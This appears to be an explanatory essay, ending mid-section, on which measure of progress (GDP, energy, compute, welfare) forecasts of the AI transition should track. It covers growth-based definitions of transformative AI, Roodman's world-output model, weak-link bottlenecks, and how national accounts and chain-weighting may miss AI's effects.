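# Which Measure of Progress Should Forecasts of the AI Transition Track?

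## What a forecast of the AI transition can measure

Forecasts of the AI transition predict when and how fast artificial intelligence will remake the world, and how people will fare as it does. Many of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some authors define this more exactly by requiring a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Other forecasts concern the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect to an overwhelming one. Forecasters disagree over which quantity to predict. The candidates include economic output, energy and physical production, computing power and AI capability, human welfare, and the control that people keep over events.

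In 2026 these quantities changed at very different rates. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In November, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that its score was above the earlier trend.

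The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, expects world output to grow at a nearly constant rate, by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the following two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI's effects in the national statistics of the United States, where most of the chips are. They found a steep rise in data center investment but only small effects on productivity and jobs, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes.

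How far along the AI transition is depends on the measure. It is well under way when measured by chips, but it has barely begun when measured by national output.

### Outcomes, inputs and proxies

An outcome variable is the quantity a forecast is about. An input is something that helps produce it. A proxy is a quantity that people expect to move with the one that matters and track instead, usually because it is easier to measure.

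If the outcome is how healthy people are, for example, hospital spending is an input and life expectancy is a proxy. Spending can double without improving health if the money is wasted, and life expectancy can hold steady while more and more people live with chronic pain. In such cases, even an accurate forecast of spending or life expectancy would be a poor forecast of health.

Whether a series is an input, a proxy or an outcome depends on the question being asked. Computing power is an input for a forecaster who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do, but it is the outcome for a utility planning how many power stations to build. Economic output is the outcome in a finance ministry's forecast, but it is a proxy for someone who cares about whether lives get better. That person needs a reason to think that output and quality of life will keep moving together.

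### Output, growth and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. A baker's flour, for example, is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. Because one person's spending is another person's income, statisticians can in theory reach the same total by adding up spending, production or incomes. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

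Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Modern statistical agencies do this by chain-weighting, which averages the growth of all goods according to their current shares of spending. In the third quarter of 2026, US output in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Real output grew at 4.3%, and higher prices accounted for the rest of the increase.

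An "annual rate" is the pace that would result if one quarter's growth continued for a year, and quarterly growth is noisy. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts a rate of 0.2% at the end of 2025, and the third-quarter rate of 4.3% was first estimated at 3.4%. A forecaster who treated the summer of 2026 as the start of an AI takeoff would also have had to treat the previous winter as evidence against one. Part of the upward revision came from spending on the AI buildout. Investment counts toward GDP, so spending on AI can raise measured output before the AI has done any useful work.

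Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. For a yearly growth rate g:

Doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.03), and one growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Over 15 years, the first grows by a bit more than half and the second grows about 51-fold.

Forecasts for the AI transition span that whole range. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several from people inside the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15% a year, which would double the size of the economy every five to seven years. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100%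 a year. The phrase would also fit two or three doublings over the decade, which is only 15 to 23% a year.

The economists Moll and Imas expect growth of something like 4 to 5% over the next 10 to 15 years. They think the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they disagree with the insiders about how much of it will reach GDP, and when. The OECD's figures are lower still. According to Xinhua, the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, provided that people come to use it more widely and intensively. If the full 0.6 points were added to 3.3% growth, the world economy would double in 18 years instead of 21.

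### The industrial revolution on six measures

The industrial revolution is the usual comparison for transformative AI, so it is useful to know which measures changed noticeably during it. Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a project that grew out of research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He listed what seemed fundamental to human well-being, looked for a data series to represent each item back to 1000 BCE, and charted the results up to 2000.

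Nobody measured subjective well-being (how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives) or social well-being (trust, friendship, community) until quite recently, so both were dropped from the list immediately. Six series remained.

| What it stands for | Series | Basis for the line before 1800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth | A slowly rising line, within historians' range of 25 to 30 years |
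| Economic well-being | GDP per person | Estimates by the economist Brad DeLong |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty | A gradual line; firmer estimates start in 1820 |
| Power to act, through energy | Energy capture per person | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris for the leading regions of West and East |
| Power to act, through technology | War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the same regions |
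| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy | Zero, because the dataset starts in 1800 |

Most of Muehlhauser's choices of measure were compromises. He chose life expectancy because it sums up hunger, disease, violence and accidents in one number. He included extreme poverty as well as GDP per person because an extra $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone living on $50,000 a year. He left out education because he regarded it mainly as an input to the other things on the list.

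War-making capacity can serve as a proxy for well-being because the abilities it requires also have peaceful uses. A society that can fly bombs to the other side of the world within hours can also fly people and goods there. One that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too. Wars also leave good records, and military strength, unlike patents, means roughly the same thing across thousands of years.

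All six series bend sharply for the better shortly after 1800. World GDP per person had stayed between about 90 and 200 (in 1990 international dollars) since ancient times. It reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Growth averaged 2.3% a year from 1900 to 2000, whereas a steady climb from 90 to 200 between 1000 BCE and 1800 would have averaged about 0.03% a year, so the bend is more than an artifact of the chart's scale. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and its peak then rose by about 36 years. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's people, yet it left no lasting bend in any of the series.

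The agreement between the six is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Three of the early lines in the table are flat or nearly flat because Muehlhauser drew them that way, either following historians' best view or because he lacked data. He is probably right about their general shape, but they can't count as three independent confirmations. Energy capture and GDP per person also overlap in what they cover. The two missing items might have behaved quite differently, since the data don't establish that people in 2000 felt better, or had closer friends, than people in 1700. Muehlhauser also assumes that the industrial revolution caused the bend, an assumption he calls quite plausibly wrong.

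### Morris's index

Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, set out to measure how well a society can master its surroundings and get things done, which he calls social development. He scores it on four traits: energy capture, organisation (using the size of the largest city as a proxy), war-making capacity and information technology. He built this series of scores to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, not to forecast the AI transition.

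Morris gives 250 points to the society that did best on each trait in 2000, and scores every other society in proportion. With four traits, the highest possible score for that year is 1,000. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, counting food, fuel and raw materials, so the West gets 250 points for that trait. The Japanese captured 104,000, so the East gets 104 ÷ 230 × 250, or about 113. Morris weights the traits equally because he sees no good reason to favour one, or to think that any other weighting would hold for 16,000 years.

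Energy still comes first in his account. An adult who takes in much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day weakens and eventually dies, and everything else a society does, from building houses to fighting wars, takes more energy. The other three traits are in a sense ways of using it. An index based on energy alone would give nearly the same history, in which the East overtakes the West around 550 CE, the West regains the lead around 1750, and scores in the industrial era far exceed all earlier ones.

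Morris nevertheless kept all four traits, because energy capture stopped being a good stand-in for the other three. Over the twentieth century, the largest cities grew fourfold, war-making capacity fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold, while energy capture per person in the West rose only about two and a half times.

Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, also rejects the idea that little happened before 1800. His energy estimates climb unevenly for thousands of years on a chart that ends around the time of Columbus, but the same numbers look like a flat line on a chart that runs to 2000. The multiples in his 2010 tables show the earlier growth more clearly than either chart. Western energy capture rose nearly eightfold between 14,000 BCE and the height of Rome, from 4,000 kilocalories to 31,000, and sixfold between 1800 and 2000, from 38,000 to 230,000. The earlier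 rise was the larger multiple, but the later one was much faster, at about 0.9% a year against 0.015%. A forecast that AI will be "as big as the industrial revolution" has to specify whether it means the multiple or the growth rate, and of which quantity.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

A measure that has moved with what we care about in the past may not keep doing so. Energy capture tracked Morris's other traits fairly well for most of 16,000 years, then fell far behind them in the century of fastest change. A proxy whose record comes from an economy run by human workers could easily fall out of step in the same way once AI does much of the work.

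Some measures move early in a transition and others move late. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to between about 1760 and 1830, but Muehlhauser places the bend in many of the global series somewhere between 1800 and 1880. A person watching world life expectancy in 1800 would have seen no sign of the change. Inputs tend to move first, which gives people time to prepare, but they can also rise sharply without leading to anything. By the time a late measure confirms the change, people may no longer be able to steer it.

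Morris asks that a trait be well documented, that experts broadly agree on what the evidence shows, and that the figures not take unreasonable effort to collect. These criteria are sensible, but they can exclude things that matter. Muehlhauser's list started with how people feel about their lives, yet his chart has no line for it. A forecaster who tracks only what is easy to count may start to treat the rest as unimportant.

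War-making capacity can rise while people lose out, and so can any average if the gains go to a few. Morris warns that his index is no guide to moral worth or happiness. Modern Japan scores far above medieval Japan, but that doesn't mean the modern Japanese are luckier. All four traits in his index could keep rising in a society that enslaved a third of its members. Muehlhauser thought the share of people who are not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but he could find no usable figures for most of history.

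## The case for tracking GDP

GDP is the obvious first candidate because governments already measure it. Statistical agencies publish it every quarter or every year under largely the same rules, and economic historians have made rough estimates going back thousands of years. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* reports that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Against that baseline, a lasting jump to 10% would be hard to miss or explain away.

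GDP covers nearly everything that people sell, so someone who forecasts it doesn't have to guess whether AI will change medicine, farming or entertainment first. GDP also depends on what buyers will pay, so an impressive demonstration that nobody has a use for adds nothing to it. Measures of computing power don't account for how useful the computing is. Jones points out that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive.

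A forecast of growth also avoids arguments about what AI really is. Ajeya Cotra, who published a forecast of transformative AI in 2020, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that the term was meant to point at AI's effects on the world, good or bad. It stays neutral on everything else, including whether one program or thousands cause those effects and whether any of them can love.

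Some of the usual complaints about GDP matter less at this scale. A revision of nearly a point, like the one for the third quarter of 2026, is a serious problem when looking for an extra half-point of growth from AI, but not when looking for growth of 20%. The way statisticians handle falling prices and new goods is a bigger worry, because it could hide even a very large change.

### Definitions based on growth

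Cotra's tenfold threshold for transformative AI comes from the industrial revolution. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, and Cotra defines transformative AI as software that causes another acceleration of that size. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson translates this into growth of about 20 to 30% a year, which would more than double the world economy in four years.

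The definition assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra accordingly speaks of systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. Such AI could exist for some time before growth picked up, if laws or habits kept people from using it. Forecasters could then use GDP to confirm that transformative AI had arrived, but not to determine when it arrived.

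In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth to define the speed of takeoff. A takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A fuller wording, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins, and likewise requires an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one. Christiano chose output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

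A doubling in n years requires yearly growth of 2^(1/n) − 1, which puts the two definitions on one scale:

| Milestone | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The OECD's forecast for 2026 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Christiano's eight-year doubling | 9.1% | 8 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20 to 30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years |
| Christiano's two-year doubling | 41% | 2 years |
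| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

A "slow" takeoff in this sense could still feel very sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives the example of AI that substitutes perfectly for human workers and whose output triples every year. Suppose human output stays constant. Four years before AI output matches it, AI produces only about 1.2% as much as people do. The whole economy then grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in successive years, and by 100% the year after. Over those first four years, total output rises 1.98-fold, just short of the doubling that would count as a slow takeoff. If human output also grew by 1% a year, it would count.

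Daniel Kokotajlo objects to both definitions in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep very capable AI out of fields like housing and medicine, and that it will therefore make few people rich.

### Roodman's model of world output

The world economy as a whole has never grown by 20 or 30% a year, but its growth has accelerated before. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They start at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and end at $73.6 trillion. The latest doubling took 19 years, whereas the early ones must have taken millennia. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this growth was faster than exponential, or "superexponential"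 in Roodman's term.

A smooth curve of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

Roodman hoped that allowing for wars, plagues and lucky inventions would give a less absurd answer, but the answer was just as absurd. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks push output up or down. He fitted the model to the historical series and simulated 10,000 futures starting from 2019. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

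The model fits most of the past well, but it misses the industrial revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, about 95% of the simulations fell short of actual output in 1820. Growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also much faster than the earlier data implied, and since 1990 it has been slower. Roodman's smooth curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046. A curve through those two points has the world economy growing by about 9% in 2026, while the OECD expects 3.2%.

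Other writers have worked out when Roodman's model would meet the definitions of transformative AI. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* measures his chart with a ruler and finds that the median path meets Cotra's definition around 2037. It also warns that the model's date for the explosion keeps moving back as newer data are added. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports even odds of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

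Roodman did not forecast an infinite economy in 2047. He notes that innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but still allows enormous growth. In a related model where growth depletes a stock of natural resources, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could spike, plunge, or do one after the other. If the long-run pattern continues, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of the next explosion.

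Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, again finds a median of 2047, which he presents as an "outside view" based on the historical record. He contrasts this with a reasonable "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. The outside view is useful against the claim that explosive growth is too strange to consider, but it is poor evidence for any particular decade because the model has drifted far from recent growth.

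### Why full automation should speed growth

Economic theory gives a better reason to expect an acceleration than a curve does. Roodman illustrates the theory with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people invest enough to double the labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If they double technology as well, they get twice as much from the same inputs, so output quadruples. They now have four times as much to invest, which is enough to triple all four in the next generation. Output then rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

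Higher output used to lead to larger populations, and so to more people having ideas, but richer societies now tend to have fewer children. Davidson points out that in theories where ideas get harder to find, a growing population is necessary just to keep growth constant, so it isn't surprising that growth hasn't risen since 1880. In the same theories, growth accelerates if more output leads to more people. AI could restore that link, since an economy can build AI workers much faster than it can raise children.

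The simplest version of the argument needs no new ideas at all. Today, a factory owner who doubles the machines without doubling the workers gets less than twice the output. Suppose instead that robots can do every job, including building more robots. Twice as many robots can then produce twice as much. If K is the value of all the robots and A is what a dollar's worth of them produces in a year, output is

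Y = AK

If people save and invest a share s of output, they add sAK worth of robots each year. The stock of robots therefore grows at the rate

sA

minus the share that wears out. Output grows at the same rate while A is constant. If A rises, the stock grows faster each year, and output grows faster still because each robot is also producing more.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4. If robots working alone could match this figure, their number would grow by 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05), about as fast as the world economy already grows. The rate would be 11% if A were 0.8 and 27% if A were 1.6.

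Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth by itself. It removes the shortage of workers, but growth then depends on how much people invest and how productive the robots are, including how quickly they can copy themselves with the materials and energy available. There is good reason to expect A to rise, because AI can also do research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic literature and distinguishes AI that lets capital "self-replicate" from AI that lets it "self-improve". It concludes that sufficiently advanced AI is likely to do both.

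### Baumol's disease and weak links

The AK argument requires robots to do every job, and most of the case against explosive growth concerns what happens if they can't. The economist William Baumol showed that industries that are hard to automate, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of GDP. Chain-weighting weights each industry's growth by its share of spending, so the industries that improve fastest can count for less and less in GDP growth.

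This has already happened to computers. In a January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, a restaurant with one cook serves no more meals with a thousand waiters than with a few. If σ is between zero and one, the extra waiters help, but even an infinite number of them would produce a finite number of meals. If σ is one or higher, enough waiters can make up for any shortage of cooks.

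Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and that nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to software, to all the work people could do remotely at a computer, and to nearly the whole economy.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Computer-based work (a third of GDP) | Nearly everything (95% of GDP) |
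| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | × 1.007 | × 1.14 | × 2.7 |
| 0.3 | × 1.009 | × 1.19 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |

If σ is 0.3, infinitely productive AI office workers would raise output by only about 19%. Spread over a decade, this would still add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the US rate. But the gain is one-time, so growth would fall back afterward.

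The results depend heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value. Studies of how easily machines replace workers typically find about 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit. They used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. A newer version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). For computer-based work, the gain is 50% when σ is 0.5, 19% when it is 0.3, and 11% when it is 0.2. Past data can't really show which value is right, because no economy has ever had a third of its work cost nothing.

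The formula also leaves out time. Machines keep taking over new tasks, and they help researchers invent better machines. Jones and Tonetti simulated both effects in the March version. They estimate that since 1950 machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If that continues, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth.

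They also tried a much faster scenario, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the newer version that Bayesian Investor describes, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Weak links can therefore delay an explosion for decades without ruling it out.

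If people always have to do a few percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, this future and the one with full automation look the same for 75 years, so GDP would give almost no sign of which one the world was heading for.

The historical estimate behind this argument is shaky. To find out how quickly machines had taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also keep the list of tasks fixed, which leaves out new goods.

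The most important reply to the weak-links argument is that the last tasks AI takes over are also the last bottlenecks. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario where growth doesn't explode. They consider slow automation one of the better objections but still think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain if automation advances fast enough.

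Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines do everything, so the dispute is largely about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and σ would no longer measure how much human labour holds the economy back. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023 and cover decades in which engineers automated one task at a time. A machine that could learn almost any job would break that pattern. But the robot forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive work will carry over to physical work, which may not happen.

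Weak links are also a reason for caution about using GDP as a warning sign. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's article, says that AI may advance rapidly while its effect on total growth looks modest for a couple of decades. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. An AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to total output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

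### Why published forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If the US economy would grow 2% a year without AI, it would be 22% larger after ten years. The lowest forecast would raise that to 23%, and the highest would make the economy 16 times as large as it is now.

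The figures are not all comparable, because some measure productivity and others GDP, and some cover the United States while others cover the world. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71% gain in productivity and Anton Korinek's scenarios of up to 18% growth, but Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years and Korinek's is for a single year. On a yearly basis, the difference is more than 200-fold.

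Much of that difference comes from assumptions about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on context and is difficult to check. He expects AI to affect only about 5% of output over the decade. Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will gradually manage harder ones. Estimates vary even among economists who share much of Acemoglu's approach. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1.

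Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may disagree about how quickly people will use it. The OECD's models project about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, because licensing, liability and regulation slow adoption in fields like health care. Goldman Sachs projects 1.5 points. It treats AI, like electricity, as a technology that firms will adopt because it is profitable. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, so a ten-year forecast depends heavily on which precedent it uses.

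The highest growth forecasts depend on AI automating research. If AI only helps people produce existing goods, it raises output once and growth then returns to its earlier rate, as it did after earlier technologies. If AI also produces ideas, the research workforce can grow as fast as the supply of chips, and each year's discoveries can speed up the next. AI Frontiers illustrates this with growth of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to weak links.

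In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were ahead. Businesses in most sectors had been slow to adopt AI, wage gaps between occupations were not closing, and patents per researcher showed no clear rise. This counts against predictions of a boom by 2026, but it is little help in judging forecasts of explosive growth in the 2030s, which also start with slow growth.

Only the highest forecasts come close to meeting Cotra's and Christiano's definitions. Adding Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percentage points to world growth of 3.3% would cut the economy's doubling time from 21 years to 15. That would be a remarkable gain by the standards of recent history, but transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, would still not have visibly arrived.

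## Why real GDP can miss an acceleration in technology

Forecasters who use GDP assume that if AI greatly speeds up technological progress, and people use the new technology, real GDP will grow faster too. That assumption could fail for two reasons. Statisticians may not record everything that AI produces, a problem that better data would solve. Or they may record it all and still find slow growth because of how real GDP combines the growth of different goods.

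### What the statistics leave out

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) traces AI through the national accounts and finds gaps at nearly every stage. The simplest gap is in how the accounts treat free products, because they measure household consumption by what people pay. In May 2025, about 15.5 million people paid for OpenAI's standard subscription, while an estimated 400 million used its products each week, so about 96% of those users added nothing directly to measured consumption. Search engines and open-source software have posed the same problem for years.

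Quality is even harder to measure, because statisticians have to separate higher prices from better products to calculate real output. They can do this fairly well for cars, whose features change slowly and are easy to list. But an AI service may improve a great deal in a few months at the same price, and statisticians have no standard way to measure the improvement. In health care, they often estimate output from costs or revenue, so a tool that helps doctors catch more cancers may add very little to measured output. Measured output could even fall if a chatbot correctly tells patients that they don't need an appointment, because the clinic would record fewer appointments even though the patients save time and money. Coyle and Poquiz expect total output to recover eventually as the economy adjusts.

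When a drug company uses AI to read contracts, the AI is an intermediate input, like the flour in a baker's loaf, so GDP doesn't count it separately. Any benefit should eventually appear in the price, quantity or quality of the drugs. GDP may still be accurate in this case, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the steam engine. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory.

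AI's effects are also scattered over many industries. In a 2024 British government survey, 27% of firms in finance, property and business services were using or testing AI, compared with 11% in construction. Such surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how much. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), at the US Federal Reserve, note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the US national accounts have no line for AI. They find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but those industries were already ahead, and the trends have not clearly changed.

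Goldman Sachs analysts tried to estimate what the official figures miss (Fortune, 2025). They started from company revenues and took out price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. They concluded that AI had added about $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion. The difference comes to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

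An error of that size matters a lot to anyone estimating AI's effect so far, but it could not hide explosive growth. If statisticians reported 3% growth when a full count would give 20%, unmeasured output would have to grow by about 17% of GDP in one year. Missing the same fraction of output every year wouldn't produce this gap, because the measured growth rate would still be right. For the gap to be that large, AI would have to improve free and unmeasured things enormously while hardly affecting what people buy and sell.

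### Imported chips

When statisticians calculate GDP from spending, they add consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center in Texas, including $70 million on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $70 million because the chips were made in Taiwan and count toward its GDP. American GDP rises by the remaining $30 million, which goes to builders, electricians and other domestic suppliers.

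The Minneapolis Fed puts US imports of AI-related products at $379 billion in 2025, up 72.6% from 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth of 2.1%, after a 0.45-point deduction for net imports of computers and parts, according to the Fed estimates in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In calculating third-quarter growth, statisticians subtracted about as much for imports of computers and chips as they added for investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

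This subtraction only removes equipment that also entered GDP as investment or as additions to stocks. If companies had not bought the chips, neither entry would exist. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, misreads the subtraction. It reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, and concludes that investment in AI is holding the American economy back.

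Estimates of AI's net contribution still vary a lot. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, called the effect of AI investment on US growth in 2025 "basically zero", according to Gizmodo, largely because so much of the equipment was imported. Soto and colleagues find a meaningful contribution from 2025 through early 2026. Their total includes all software investment, one of its largest items, and they warn that the result depends on strong assumptions about what to include.

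Subtracting imports is the right way to measure American production, but it makes American GDP a poor measure of how much AI hardware Americans are installing. Forecasters who use gross world product mostly avoid this problem, since one country's imports are another's exports.

### Powerful technologies and small shares of spending

Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, doubts that AI will ever produce a lasting rise in measured growth. In *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion piece in the Gulf Times, he writes that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." He imagines that by 2070 AI has given the world a drug that provides a hundred years of perfect health, made for next to nothing in automated factories running on cheap fusion power. The drug would transform human life but count for almost nothing in GDP, because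 people would spend so little on it.

Turner takes an example from the economist Martin Feldstein. By 2017, a smartphone had thousands of times the processing power of the largest computers of the 1960s, yet the telecoms sector's share of GDP had barely changed over three decades. Turner also expects companies to waste much of AI's power on competing with each other. If one law firm uses AI to search every precedent and the opposing firm buys the same tool, neither gains a lasting advantage and nobody else benefits.

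The drug example shows that a technology's share of GDP is a bad guide to its importance, but not that growth would stay low. If the drug became cheap gradually, its growing output would add to GDP while people were still spending heavily on it. The doctors and nurses it put out of work could also produce something else. Whether total growth sped up would depend on how fast the output of other goods rose and how much weight each had in the total.

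### How chain-weighting works

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) uses an economy with two goods to show why the weights matter. In the first year, people buy 3 units each of apples and brass, at $1 per unit. Then someone invents a better way to make brass. Its price falls to 10 cents and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

The value of output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but rises by only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. Both calculations are correct and use the same quantities.

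The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used fixed prices until 1996, when it switched to chain-weighting. For a single step like this one, its formula takes the geometric mean of the two answers, √(3 × 1.36), so real GDP roughly doubles. It then repeats the calculation for the next period with updated prices and links the results into a chain. When the periods are very short, the choice between old and new prices stops mattering and the growth rate is simply

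g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where s₁ is the share of spending that goes to good 1, g₁ is the growth rate of its quantity, and so on for all n goods. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real GDP.

Spending shares change as prices and quantities change. Brass took half of all spending before the invention and takes a third afterward, even though people buy five times as much of it, so further growth in brass counts for less. This is often reasonable, because a household with no light at night will pay a lot for its first lamp and very little for its fiftieth.

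### The condition for GDP to track utility

Economists use a number called utility to describe how well people satisfy their preferences. The chain-weighted formula tracks utility exactly if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that the share of their budget people spend on each good doesn't change with wealth. If someone with homothetic preferences has their budget doubled while prices stay the same, they buy twice as much of everything.

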